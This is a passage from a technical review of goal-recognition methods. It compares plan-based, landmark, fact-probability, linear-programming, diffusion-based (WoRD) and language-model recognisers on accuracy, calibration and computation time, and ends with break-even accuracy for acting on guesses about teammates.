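| Keep plans where possible | 149 | 50 s | 33.9% |
| Drop unlikely goals | 151 | 75 s | 40.5% |
| Both rules | 91 | 36 s | 40.2% |
| Never replan | 9 | 7 s | 9.5% |

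With both rules, the recogniser made about a third as many calls and ranked the true goal first twice as often. Vered and Kaminka attribute much of the gain to the dropped goals. Each wrong goal left on the list is another chance for error, particularly when a planner with little time returns a poor path to it. A recogniser that never replanned did no better than guessing. Such a recogniser can mistake an efficient agent for one that has strayed, because the agent may take a different but equally short route from the one the planner found.

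Dropping a goal is also risky because the recogniser cannot restore it later. A person who walks round an obstacle may briefly head away from the true destination. The rules save less computation when goals are close together. After Vered and Kaminka added nine goals near the existing ones, the two rules together cut the number of calls by 44% instead of 66%, and the true goal ranked first only 26% of the time.

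### Estimates instead of plans

Other recognisers do not need complete plans. One approach uses landmarks, which are facts or actions that every plan for a goal must include. Pereira and colleagues extract the landmarks for each goal once, before the agent acts, and then score each goal by the share of its landmarks that the agent has achieved. A landmark shared by three goals counts a third as much as one that belongs to a single goal. In their blocks example, after the agent takes E off A and stacks it on D, RED scores 0.58, SAD 0.44 and BED 0.42. RED is ahead of BED because block R was clear and on the table from the start, which already satisfied two of RED's landmarks, and not because of either action.

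Landmark-based recognition has little evidence to use when a goal has few landmarks. Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Probability Vector Based Goal Recognition*, point out that on an open grid the only landmarks are the start and the goal. They therefore use every fact in the domain and estimate how likely each one is to become true on the way to each goal. If a goal has two equally good routes, a cell on only one of them has a probability of 0.5. To estimate these probabilities without searching for plans, they sample ten sets of useful actions per goal from a simplified model in which facts never stop being true. A goal's score is how much closer the observations have brought the state to the facts expected for that goal, compared with the starting state. In one example, two moves reduce the distance for the true goal from 1.87 to 1.73, a score of 0.14. A goal loses points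 for observed facts that should never occur on the way to it.

A third approach, linear programming, calculates how often a plan would use each action instead of searching for the plan itself. Meneguzzi and colleagues look for the counts with the lowest total cost that satisfy certain constraints, such as covering the observed actions and including at least one action from each set that no plan can avoid entirely. The calculation ignores the order of actions and allows fractions, such as half a move, so the result may not be a plan that anyone could carry out. Its cost never exceeds that of the lowest-cost real plan. For each goal, the recogniser calculates this cost with and without the observations, and it returns the goals with the smallest difference. The difference between two underestimates can be too high or too low, so the ranking may be wrong.

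Linear programming can also allow for false observations. In one of the paper's examples, the last of eight observations is false. If the calculation must include all eight, the cost differences are 10 for the true goal and 8 for the other, so the recogniser chooses the wrong goal. If the calculation can ignore one observation, the differences are 4 and 6, and the recogniser chooses correctly.

### Accuracy beside time

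Wilken and colleagues compared five recognisers on the same 15 planning domains. The table gives average precision after the observer has seen the first 30%, the first 50% and all of the actions. The times are totals for 20 goals, which the researchers extrapolated from the average time per goal and observation.

| Recogniser | Precision, 30% | Precision, 50% | Precision, 100% | Time, 10 observations | Time, 100 observations |
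|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters and Sardina, full plans | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 348 s | 3,244 s |
| Ramírez and Geffner (2009), simplified plans | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 108 s | 1,088 s |
| Linear programming (2021 version) | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 70 s | 698 s |
| Landmarks | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 5.7 s | 5.7 s |
| Fact probabilities | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |

The fact-probability recogniser was the fastest and, on average, the most precise. The landmark and fact-probability methods do nearly all their computation before the first observation, so longer observation sequences add almost no time. The slowest recogniser, which searches for full plans, was the least precise when given every action.

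Precision varied widely between domains, which the averages don't show. In a domain where drivers and trucks deliver packages, full plans had a precision of 0.73 after half the actions, against 0.56 for fact probabilities. With every action observed, the landmark method reached 1.00 in nine domains but only 0.27 in the blocks domain. Pereira and colleagues had proved that, with complete and accurate observations, the true goal always ranks highest unless one candidate goal is part of another. Either the blocks problems included such goals or the two implementations differed.

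Meneguzzi and colleagues used a different measure on 12 domains, most of them the same. They computed the exact set of goals that fit the observations, then scored each recogniser by its agreement ratio, the overlap between its answer and that set. The figures below are for agents that followed optimal plans.

| Recogniser | Agreement, 10% of actions | Agreement, average | Agreement, average with false observations | Time without false observations |
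|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramírez and Geffner, planner | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.29 s |
| Landmarks | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.61 | under 0.01 s |
| Linear programming | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.63 s |

The paper reports that linear programming is twice as fast as the planner, but its tables show the planner taking less than half as long as linear programming. Solving the linear program takes only about 0.02 seconds, and preparation accounts for nearly all the remaining time, so a better implementation might make linear programming the faster method.

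Linear programming does better here than in the comparison by Wilken and colleagues, partly because the measures treat ties differently. When two goals fit the observations equally well, a recogniser that returns both has a precision of 0.5, and one that picks between them at random has the same precision on average. The agreement ratio is 1 for the first recogniser and 0.5 for the second. In the 15-domain comparison, linear programming returned 2.6 goals on average and fact probabilities, the fastest method, returned 1.1, so some of the fastest method's single answers were probably guesses between goals that the observations did not distinguish.

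### Doing the work in advance

An observer that knows the candidate goals and the starting point beforehand can prepare reference paths, as the recognisers by Tesch and colleagues in the previous section do. With five routes to each of 20 goals, the planner has to find 100 paths before the agent moves and none afterwards. Vered and Kaminka's version that never replans stores only one path per goal, and its poor results show the danger of storing too few. More paths take longer to prepare and compare, and all of them may be useless if the agent starts somewhere else or someone closes a corridor.

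Learned recognisers shift computation from recognition to training. A recogniser that has learned a policy for each goal does not need to call a planner. Recognisers that use diffusion models or language models also depend on earlier training. This saves computation for an observer that will face the same kind of task thousands of times. The saving is less clear for a robot that enters a new building every week, because published recognition times usually leave out training time.

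### When the answer comes too late

With 20 goals, the full-plan recogniser in the 15-domain comparison takes about 32 seconds to process each new observation. A teammate who acts every second would finish a ten-step task before the observer had analysed the first step. Even instant computation would not help if the goal became clear only on the last step, because the observer would have no time left to respond.

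Vered and Kaminka measured how much time early recognition saves, using two simulated robots on a soccer field. One robot drove to one of four positions, and the other had to move to a matching position to support it. Averaged over 12 combinations of starting point and destination, the second robot needed 8.8 seconds when it was told the destination in advance and 22.6 seconds when it waited for its teammate to arrive. With goal recognition it needed 15.7 seconds, about halfway between the two.

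*Dealing with Ambiguity in Plan Recognition under Time Constraints* (Fagundes, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2014) describes a recogniser that decides whether to keep watching or to ask. It starts with a library of plans and removes those that the observations contradict. It also records how long it took in earlier episodes to narrow the candidates to one plan from the same step in the same situation. In the paper's soccer example, the average for a player at one spot was 12.92 time steps after eight episodes. The ninth took 15, raising the average to 13.15. The recogniser also counts how often each plan has been correct. If two plans remain with counts of 20 and 5, it gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%.

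After each observation, the recogniser compares the expected wait with the deadline for a useful response, and the probability of the leading plan with a threshold. Suppose the expected wait is 21 steps, the deadline is 10 steps away and the threshold is 75%. If the two plans have probabilities of 80% and 20%, the recogniser can act on the leading plan without confirmation. If they have probabilities of 60% and 40%, it should ask, because the expected wait is longer than the time left and the leading plan is below the threshold. If the deadline were 30 steps away, it could keep watching in either case, but at 60% and 40% it would have no reliable guess to act on if the wait ran past the deadline.

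Asking also has drawbacks, since people may answer slowly or ignore a system that interrupts too often. Fagundes and colleagues tested only whether the estimates stabilised in a small simulation, not whether an agent performed better by using them. An average wait can also mislead. If the wait is 2 steps half the time and 40 the other half, the expected wait is 21 steps, so a recogniser with a deadline of 10 would ask even in the half of cases that would resolve in 2 steps.

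### Who is on which team?

An observer of several agents may also have to work out which of them are cooperating. Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning...*, study four agents in two teams of two. Each team has its own set of seven blocks and has to stack two, three or four of them in a certain order, which gives 42 + 210 + 840 = 1,092 possible goals per team. The agents can pair up in three ways, and either pair can have either set of blocks, so the observer has 6 × 1,092² = 7,154,784 hypotheses to consider. With six agents in three pairs, there would be about 117 billion.

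Their recogniser uses a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to build the stacks. The network takes a team and a goal as input and gives the probability of each action. To score a hypothesis, the recogniser enters the supposed teams and goals and adds up the log-probabilities of the actions the agents took. The score for one team does not depend on what the other team is building, so the score of a complete hypothesis is the sum of two team scores. With six possible pairs, two sets of blocks and 1,092 goals, the recogniser needs 13,104 team scores at each step to calculate all seven million totals.

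Branch-and-bound search finds the best totals without computing them all. Suppose the best hypothesis so far scores −7. Under a different arrangement of the teams, the best goal for one team scores −6 and the best for the other scores −5. No pair of goals under that arrangement can score higher than −11, so the recogniser can discard all 1.2 million pairs. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so further observations cannot raise a score. If an arrangement's bound from an earlier step is too low, the recogniser can therefore skip it without updating its team scores. For the remaining arrangements, it sorts each team's goals from best to worst and combines them from the top down. The actual method keeps the ten best hypotheses, so it compares each bound with the tenth-best score.

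At every step, this branch-and-bound search ranked the same hypothesis first as an exhaustive search did. By the last step, it had to construct only 10 complete hypotheses instead of 7.15 million, but over a whole run it was only 2.4 to 2.9 times faster. The exhaustive search also reuses the team scores, and branch-and-bound avoided only 40% to 50% of the work of updating them.

The recogniser identified the teams after 1.6 steps on average. It took 6.4 steps to identify the teams and both goals when the agents made no random moves, and 7.2 steps when a fifth of the steps were random. The runs lasted 7.0 and 8.4 steps on average, respectively, so the observer learned the goals when the stacks were almost finished. The exhaustive search reached the same answers at the same steps, so the delay came from the evidence and not from the search.

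These results come from five runs at each noise level, in favourable conditions. Each team had its own blocks, so an agent revealed its team as soon as it touched one. The recogniser was right at the end of every run, but by then it could see the finished stacks, and its scoring penalised any goal the agents had not achieved. Thomas and colleagues leave shared resources and missing observations to future work. If teams compete for the same blocks, what one team does may depend on what the other is building, and the scores may no longer separate as clearly.

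### Does accuracy have to be slow?

A given method often makes more errors when it uses less computation. In the Block Words results from the first section, for example, the greedy planner was faster than the optimal one but less accurate. Unless PSPACE-complete problems can be solved quickly, no recogniser can be both fast and exact on every classical planning problem.

The trade-off between computation and accuracy is much weaker across different methods. Branch-and-bound saved time without changing the answer because the team scores could be added together. Vered and Kaminka's rules saved time and improved the ranking. The fact-probability recogniser beat much slower ones on average, perhaps partly because it samples several ways of reaching each goal, whereas the cost difference depends on only two plans per goal. A slow recogniser may spend its time computing an exact value that is only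 loosely related to what the agent will do.

### Errors that computation cannot remove

Goal recognition can remain ambiguous even when the calculation is exact. Meneguzzi and colleagues computed the exact sets of possible goals for blocks problems with 20 candidate goals. When the observer saw a tenth of the actions, usually one or two, an average of 8.3 goals had an optimal plan that fitted them. The average fell to 2.0 with 30% of the actions and 1.2 with half. A faster computer can bring a recogniser's answer closer to the exact set, but it cannot make that set smaller. Counting plans or using priors might favour one of the remaining goals, but only by adding assumptions about how the agent chooses.

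The smart flat shows a different limit. The person drinks two beers in front of the television, goes back to the kitchen and then walks to the bathroom. The candidate goals are preparing a meal, watching television, taking a shower and using the toilet. For the first four moves after the person leaves the couch, the shower and the toilet have equal probabilities, which rise to 49.5% each. The toilet's probability jumps to 73% only on the fifth move, when the person reaches it, which is too late for an assistant to do much.

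The recogniser had also observed 28 earlier actions, including the drinking, but leaving them out did not change the ranking at any step. No plan for using a toilet requires beer, so in a model containing only actions and their costs, drinking beer is not evidence of where the person is going. Wilken and colleagues added statistics from past behaviour to the planning model. After very little training, the combined recogniser identified the correct goal much earlier in their tests.

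## Do recognisers know when the evidence is ambiguous?

While the person in the smart flat walked towards the bathroom, the recogniser gave the shower and the toilet a probability of 49.5% each. This reflected the evidence fairly, though an assistant could do little with it. If the person showers on half of such trips, a recogniser that always reported 95% for the shower would name the right goal just as often, but an assistant that trusted it would heat the water every time.

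### What accuracy hides

Imagine 100 cars that enter a roundabout and follow the same arc. Half will leave by the north exit and half by the east exit, and nothing in their movement yet shows which. A cautious observer gives each exit a 50% probability and picks one at random if it has to name one. A hasty observer also picks at random but gives its pick a 95% probability. Both name the right exit for about 50 cars, so they are equally accurate.

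Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, use three further measures that separate them. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the truth:

Brier = Σⱼ (pⱼ − yⱼ)²

Here pⱼ is the probability the observer gives to goal j, and yⱼ is 1 for the true goal and 0 for every other goal. The score runs from 0, for certainty about the true goal, to 2, for certainty about a wrong one. The cautious observer scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 for every car. The hasty observer scores 0.005 when it is right and 1.805 when it is wrong, an average of 0.905.

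The second measure is the average probability the observer assigns to the true goal in the worst 10% of moments. Statisticians call this kind of average the conditional value at risk. The third is the confident-and-wrong rate, the share of moments at which the observer assigns a probability of at least 92% to a wrong goal.

| Observer | Accuracy | Brier score (lower is better) | True goal, worst 10% | Confident and wrong |
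|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Hasty | 50% | 0.905 | 0.05 | 50% |

No single measure is enough. An observer that always gives 25% to each of four exits is never confidently wrong and never gives the true exit less than 25%. If cars use the exits equally often, it is also calibrated, because each exit is the right one a quarter of the time. But it learns nothing from watching, so its accuracy is only 25% and its Brier score is 0.75. The Brier score penalises both vagueness and false certainty, so a poor score alone can't show which one caused it. None of the measures in *WoRD* tests calibration directly, which would mean collecting every prediction a recogniser made at, say, 70% and counting how often it was right.

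### Why filters and classifiers settle early

A Kalman filter tracks a moving object by predicting its next position and correcting the prediction with a noisy measurement. It represents uncertainty about the position as a single bell curve. The Online Waypoint Recognizer, which Guo, Surve and colleagues published in 2025, runs one such filter for each candidate goal and favours the goals whose filters predict the measurements best. A bell curve has one peak, so it cannot represent both possible positions of an agent that may pass on either side of an obstacle, and its centre may fall inside the obstacle.

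Small errors in the predicted motion also accumulate. Suppose each measurement is 1.3 times as probable under goal A as under goal B, only because the filter's reference path to A lies slightly closer to the agent. After ten measurements the ratio is 1.3¹⁰, or about 14, and A has a probability of 93%. Random sensor noise tends to cancel out over many measurements, but a fixed error in the model does not. A particle filter replaces the bell curve with many weighted guesses, which can lie on both sides of an obstacle. It still needs a model of how the agent moves, and a few of the guesses may soon carry nearly all the weight.

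A classifier is a neural network that turns the observed path directly into a probability for each goal. It is usually trained to minimise cross-entropy, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave the true goal. Anschel and Keren argue that this penalty makes classifiers certain too early, because each training example is labelled with only one goal even when the path fits several.

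That explanation is incomplete. If the network treated the 100 arcs as identical, the average penalty would be 0.69 for a 50% answer and 1.52 for a 95% answer, so training would favour the cautious answer. But no two recorded arcs are exactly alike. A large enough network can memorise each training car's quirks and assign almost 100% probability to the exit that car took, which brings the penalty close to zero. It then makes equally confident predictions for new cars, even though their quirks reveal nothing about where they are going.

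### A denoising chain for each goal

Anschel and Keren's recogniser, WoRD (Waypoint Recognition with Diffusion), appeared in November 2026. It uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. During training, a program takes recorded routes to known goals and adds random noise to each in 100 small steps until nothing recognisable remains. The network learns to predict that noise from the noisy route and the goal's coordinates. It can then work backwards from pure noise to produce a plausible route to a given goal. It learns from the recordings how agents steer around obstacles, so nobody has to write equations of motion.

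In a second stage of training, the network also receives the first 30% to 90% of each route. Training both abilities at once was unstable because the network could copy the observed part instead of learning about routes in general.

During recognition, WoRD runs a separate denoising chain for each candidate goal. After each new observation, it does the following for every goal:

1. It takes its previous estimate of the whole route to that goal and adds noise up to step 20 of the 100. Starting from this estimate instead of from pure noise saves four-fifths of the denoising steps.
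2. It removes the noise step by step, and at each step shifts the route towards the positions it has observed.
3. It measures how well the finished routes match the observations, averaging over 50 samples, and uses Bayes' rule to turn the results for all the goals into a posterior.
4. It stores the route for the next update.

A route's log-likelihood is −½ × Σ (distance / sensor error)², where distance is measured between each observed position and the route's position at the same time. With a typical sensor error of 0.1 metres, a route that misses one observation by 0.1 metres scores −0.5, and a route that misses it by 0.3 metres scores −4.5. If these routes lead to two goals that were equally probable beforehand, the first goal now has a probability of 98%. The slope of this formula gives the direction of the shift in step 2.

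In one of the paper's examples, an agent starts at the bottom of a square world with a round obstacle in the middle and two goals beyond it. While the agent skirts the obstacle's lower edge, routes to both goals fit its path, so the posterior stays nearly even between them. Once the agent passes to the left, any route to the right-hand goal must bend awkwardly over the obstacle, and the probability shifts to the left-hand goal. The chains share no information, so a good fit for one goal does not distort the routes to the other.

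### Results at roundabouts and crossings

Anschel and Keren tested WoRD in three simulated worlds and on two sets of drone recordings from Germany, one of vehicles at roundabouts and one of pedestrians at intersections. The candidate goals in the recordings were places where many journeys ended. For each set, they trained on some locations and tested on another. They trained every method five times and tested each version on 100 recorded journeys.

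Among the comparison methods was a simple rule based on distance and heading. Another, the Reverse Diffuser, used WoRD's network but started from pure noise at every update and compared its routes with the observations only after finishing them. These are the results for vehicles at roundabouts:

| Recogniser | Accuracy | Brier score | True goal, worst 10% | Confident and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
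| Distance and heading | 33% | 0.63 | 0.02 | 45% |
| Kalman filters | 53% | 0.42 | 0.06 | 30% |
| Particle filter | 63% | 0.31 | 0.14 | 25% |
| Classifier | 63% | 0.32 | 0.05 | 48% |
| Reverse Diffuser | 65% | 0.27 | 0.18 | 22% |
| WoRD | 71% | 0.22 | 0.34 | 14% |

The particle filter and the classifier are almost equally accurate, but the classifier's confident-and-wrong rate is nearly twice as high. Vehicles follow the same circular arc for most of the journey and their exit becomes clear only at the end, so a recogniser can be overconfident for a long time. The results for pedestrians were similar. WoRD had an accuracy of 66% and a confident-and-wrong rate of 17%, against 57% and 51% for the classifier.

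Committing early does less harm when goals become clear quickly. In the easiest simulation, with three goals and one obstacle, the classifier was right 88% of the time and WoRD 85%, but the classifier was confidently wrong 25% of the time, compared with 5% for WoRD. With four goals and obstacles that forced the agent through two forks, WoRD was right 78% of the time and the classifier 68%. The Kalman filters' accuracy fell from 81% in the easiest simulation to 31% for pedestrians, whose movements their handwritten motion model described poorly.

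Some of these figures contradict one another. A classifier that is right at 63% of moments is wrong at 37%, so it cannot be confidently wrong at 48%. In the easiest simulation, its figures for being right (88%) and confidently wrong (25%) also add up to more than 100%. WoRD's figures conflict too. When it gives a wrong exit a probability of at least 92%, the true exit can have at most 8%. If this happened at 14% of moments, the true exit's average probability in the worst 10% could not exceed 0.08, but the paper reports 0.34. The paper defines all these measures over the same moments, so at least one calculation must differ from its definition. WoRD may still lead after a correction, since it did best on all four measures in both sets of recordings, but the size of the gaps is uncertain. Its lead in accuracy over the Reverse Diffuser was also small enough that their 95% confidence intervals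 overlap.

### Does WoRD calculate the true posterior?

Anschel and Keren describe WoRD's posterior as calibrated, but the method departs from Bayes' rule, which requires the probability of the observations under typical routes to a goal. WoRD first steers its routes towards the observations and then measures how well the routes fit them, so it uses the same evidence more than once.

The grid with goals A and B shows the effect. After two moves east, counting paths gives A a probability of 82%, because only 15 of B's 70 shortest paths begin that way. A recogniser that steered its sampled routes perfectly would draw only from those 15 for B, so every sample would fit the observed moves and the two goals would tie. In practice, WoRD's learned model is harder to steer into unusual routes, so those routes fit somewhat worse and some of the lost evidence is recovered. Even so, WoRD's belief may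 stay spread across goals partly because the method discounts evidence, and only partly because the evidence is ambiguous.

In *Calibrated Test-Time Guidance for Bayesian Inference*, Geyfman, Draxler and colleagues (2026) found a related fault in common ways of steering diffusion models, though they did not test WoRD. At each denoising step, the correct shift depends on an average over all the clean results the noisy sample could still become. Common methods replace this average with a single estimate or a simplified distribution. Geyfman and colleagues prove that these shortcuts generally lead to the wrong posterior and that extra computation does not correct it. WoRD also takes a shortcut by comparing the noisy route itself with the observations.

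WoRD needs a known, differentiable model of the sensor, so it can handle a sensor that sometimes reports nothing only if a smooth approximation is available. With four goals, an update takes 12.2 milliseconds, compared with 1.9 for the Kalman filters and 199 for the Reverse Diffuser. The paper describes WoRD's computation time as insensitive to the number of goals, but its timings rise from 6.8 milliseconds with two goals to 12.2 with four.

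The most serious limit is the fixed list of goals. In a small simulated world with two goals, the researchers removed the true goal from the list and added two irrelevant ones. By the end of all 200 episodes, the Kalman filters assigned at least 90% probability to a wrong goal. The particle filter did so in 38% of episodes and WoRD in 3%. But WoRD still gave its leading candidate, which was always wrong, an average probability of 80%. A teammate using the 75% threshold from the earlier soccer example would often have acted on a wrong goal. *IntentVLM (2026)* avoids a fixed list by having a video-language model propose candidate goals before it selects one, though its proposals could also omit the true goal.

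### Language models as recognisers

A language model can also act as a recogniser by reading a description of the problem and replying with a probability for each goal. In May 2026, *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* reported a test of four models on problems involving blocks, a campus, package deliveries and dock-worker robots. The test used 429 problems at each level of partial observation and 163 with every action visible, with an average of about 14 candidate goals per problem. It compared the models with the landmark recogniser, which scores goals by the necessary steps already achieved.

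| Recogniser (May 2026) | Accuracy, 10% of actions | Accuracy, 50% | Accuracy, 100% | Goals returned, 10% | Goals returned, 100% | Precision, 10% | Precision, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45% | 69% | 99% | 1.3 | 1.2 | 39% | 89% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 77% | 97% | 4.9 | 1.3 | 28% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 45% | 79% | 4.6 | 1.3 | 15% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 36% | 45% | 4.1 | 1.8 | 16% | 32% |
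| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 7% | 25% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3% | 24% |

Precision here is calculated for each problem and then averaged. Qwen's figures are low largely because it often returned no usable answer.

When every action is visible, a recogniser can find the goal without prediction by applying the actions to the starting state one at a time and checking which goal is true at the end. GPT-4o missed the true goal in more than half of these problems. The paper concludes that the model relied on general knowledge of which goals sound plausible and failed to combine the observations. GPT-4o always included the right goal in the campus domain, which had only two candidates, but did so in only 25% of problems in the dock domain, where full plans averaged 52 actions.

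GPT-4o used the added evidence to discard wrong goals, but it did not become more likely to include the true one. It returned 4.1 goals on average when it saw a tenth of the actions and 1.8 when it saw all of them. Its accuracy went from 44% to 45%, whereas shortening its answers at random would have lowered it to about 20%. This pattern is dangerous for a teammate, because the answers look more decisive while the true goal is missing just as often.

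The models' explanations suggest several causes for the errors. GPT-4o once gave every goal the same score and wrote that this was because none of them mentioned block D, although several did. It also tended to favour the first goal on the list. GPT-5.4 once worked out an entirely wrong stack of ten blocks despite being given every move. Some errors may come from the prompt, which did not mention that the list of actions could have gaps. Qwen sometimes called a list with gaps impossible and stopped there.

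With every action visible, GPT-OSS-20B also produced far more text, about 7,800 tokens (word fragments) per problem, compared with 1,100 for GPT-5.4 and 900 for GPT-4o. The prompt asked for probabilities before the explanation, so that the explanation would not influence the scores, but GPT-OSS-20B evidently did much of its reasoning before it began the formatted answer. The gap between the models may therefore reflect how much each one reasoned about the actions as well as how capable it was. Qwen produced about 18,000 tokens per problem, but length alone did not help it.

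GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time of the experiments, and no one appears to have run the same test on a later model. Skill at planning would not be enough to show that a later model can recognise goals. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) describes models that compete with the best classical planners at producing plans, yet GPT-5.4 did much worse than a simple landmark count at recognising goals.

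### Many tied goals, or one unreliable answer

Returning many goals raises accuracy but lowers precision. In the blocks domain, with a tenth of the actions visible, GPT-OSS-20B returned an average of 6.6 of about 20 goals and included the right one 63% of the time, while the landmark method returned 1.3 and included it 44% of the time. A teammate that had to pick one goal would do better with the landmark method, which had a precision of 38%, compared with 20% for GPT-OSS-20B.

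The longer list of goals may still be closer to what the evidence supports. Meneguzzi and colleagues calculated exactly, on similar blocks problems, that an average of 8.3 goals were consistent with a tenth of the actions. The landmark recogniser returned so few goals because its scores seldom tie exactly, even when the difference between them means little.

Standard benchmarks can hide how fragile the landmark recogniser's answers are, because they seldom include several different plans for the same goal. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* describes a test with five plans for each goal. With half the actions visible, the recogniser's precision was 90% if identifying the goal from any one of the five plans counted as success, but 54% if it had to identify the goal from each of the five. With a tenth of the actions visible, the figures were 57%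 and 13%, yet the recogniser returned only about 1.5 goals on average. The number of goals it returned was therefore little indication that a different plan for the same goal would have changed its answer.

The language models in the May 2026 test gave a probability for every goal, but the paper scored only the goals ranked first, so it does not show whether goals given a 60% probability were correct 60% of the time. A model's confidence rating can also be a poor guide to what the model has taken into account. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) examines models that answer questions about images and rate their confidence in their reading of the image. When the researchers varied parts of one model's written reasoning, its confidence barely changed in 64% to 73% of cases. After training intended to calibrate the model's confidence, the range was 70% to 79%.

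Another approach is to build the structure of Bayes' rule into the procedure. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a language model predicts what a person would do under each candidate goal, compares the predictions with what the person did, and passes a probability for each goal to the robot's planner. The language model still judges how well the predictions match, so the structure does not guarantee calibrated probabilities.

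### Ambiguity and the decision to answer

A recogniser that represents ambiguity well may still answer too soon. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) gave four language models a related task in November 2026. A simulated person had false beliefs about a robot's starting state and had told the robot only part of the goal. The models saw the plan the person expected the robot to follow and had to name the complete goal without a list of candidates. In a planetary rover domain, Qwen3.5-27B found 75% of the missing parts but gave exactly the right goal in only 52% of problems. In a satellite domain, it gave exactly the right goal in 12%.

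None of the models asked a question before answering. The prompt requested the goal directly, which may have discouraged questions, but the models could not tell from the plan alone which of its results the person wanted. In a second experiment, Sikes and Sreedharan told the models to ask questions, and another language model played the person and answered them. The models did much better in some domains.

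*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) separates two reasons agents answer too soon. Its agents gathered evidence step by step and recorded which answers they still considered possible. On one set of tasks, most premature answers from agents without special training came while their notes still listed several possibilities, so the agents had recorded the ambiguity and answered anyway. On another set, 38% to 72% of the premature answers came with notes that were already overconfident, a problem that better calibration would help with.

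## When does acting on a guess about a teammate do more harm than good?

Acting on an early guess can be reasonable when a wrong guess does little harm. A cook who clears a burner for a colleague who turns out not to need it loses a few seconds, but draining the colleague's pot on a wrong guess ruins dinner. Whether a recogniser is accurate enough depends on how much harm its errors do and, in a team, on whether several observers make the same errors at the same time.

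### The break-even accuracy

Suppose that acting on a correct reading of a teammate gains 1, acting on a wrong reading loses L, and ignoring the teammate gains nothing. If the reading is right with probability p, the average gain from acting is:

p − (1 − p) × L

This is positive only when p exceeds L / (1 + L), the break-even accuracy. It is 50% if L is 1, 75% if L is 3, and 90% if L is 9. The 75% threshold in the earlier soccer example would therefore suit a task in which a wrong move does three times as much harm as a right one does good.

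Charles Elkan described this kind of threshold for classifiers in 2001. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) apply it to teams in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, and argue that accuracy alone cannot show whether a team should act on a recogniser's output.

An observer with calibrated probabilities can do better than the recogniser's average accuracy suggests, because it can choose which readings to act on. Suppose L is 3, and a recogniser gives half of its readings a probability of 95% and the other half 45%, and both figures match how often those readings are right. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so acting on every reading loses 0.2 on average. If the observer acts only on the 95% readings, it gains 0.8 on each of those and nothing on the rest, an average of 0.4. If the recogniser reported 95% for every reading, the observer couldn't tell which ones to act on.

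The formula also depends on how well the team would do by ignoring the guess. In records of the board game Diplomacy, players correctly judged whether a message was a lie 91.4% of the time. Since most messages were honest, a player who trusted every one would have been right 94.9% of the time. Beaumaster and Schrater calculate that acting on a suspicion would help only if believing one lie did more harm than six false accusations.

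### Three teams that can manage without guessing

Beaumaster and Schrater measured the break-even accuracy in three simulated tasks. In each, the agents achieve something even if nobody tries to read anybody.

In task assignment, twelve workers each follow one of ten hidden rules, each suited to a certain type of task. Left alone, the workers pick tasks of their own type and do fairly well. A coordinator that guesses their rules can assign one worker to a task each round. If it chooses the wrong type of task, the penalty ranges from a wasted round to losing the worker for several rounds, depending on the setting.

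In Level-Based Foraging, six agents with skill levels from 1 to 3 gather food on a 10-by-10 grid. Some food is too heavy for one agent, so several must combine their levels to lift it. The agents have a simple built-in strategy, but a coordinator that guesses their levels can form better groups. If a group turns out to be too weak to lift the food, the team receives a penalty.

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the cooperative card game Hanabi as a test of reasoning about other players' beliefs and intentions. Players see everyone's cards except their own. Together they build five coloured stacks, each running from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points. A player can use one of a limited number of tokens to point out every card of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand. The team loses a life when someone plays a card that does not fit, and scores zero if it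 runs out of lives. If a player discards the last copy of a card, nobody can complete its stack.

Beaumaster and Schrater gave each of four players a hidden convention for interpreting hints. Under convention A, a colour hint means "play the newest of these cards" and a rank hint means "keep these cards". Convention B is the reverse. A player who misjudges a teammate's convention may cause that teammate to play a card it should have kept. A team that gives only hints that are safe under both conventions avoids this risk, but it scores 11 to 13 points on average, compared with 18 to 20 for a team that knows every player's convention.

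For all three tasks, a benefit of 0 means the team does as well as one that ignores its guesses, and a benefit of 1 means it does as well as one that knows the truth. The researchers controlled how often the agents' beliefs were wrong and found the accuracy at which the benefit crossed zero.

| Task | Break-even accuracy at the lowest cost of error | At the highest cost tested |
|---|---|---|
| Task assignment | 66% (wasted round) | 78% (worker lost for several rounds) |
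| Level-Based Foraging | 32% (no penalty) | 64% (full penalty) |
| Hanabi | 62% (five lives) | 85% (one life) |

In task assignment, the simple formula matched the measured break-even accuracies to within one percentage point. These accuracies imply that a wrong assignment lost 1.9 times as much as a correct one gained in the mildest setting and 3.5 times as much in the harshest. In a modified version of the task where workers stood idle without a coordinator, there was no break-even accuracy, because a wrong assignment had nothing to disrupt.

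The observers in these tasks infer a rule, a skill level or a convention, not a destination or a plan, so the percentages do not apply to goal recognition. The formula still applies, because it depends only on the probability of an error and the harm it does.

### Errors that never reach the costly outcome

If a foraging coordinator underestimates an agent's level, it sends more agents than the food requires. The group never fails to lift the food, so raising the penalty for failure does not affect these errors. The break-even accuracy for underestimates was 70% whatever the penalty, because the surplus agents could have been gathering food elsewhere. Overestimates can produce a group that is too weak to lift the food. When the penalty was low, acting on overestimates never did worse than not acting, and they became the more dangerous error only when the penalty rose above about 1.3 times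 its full value in the table.

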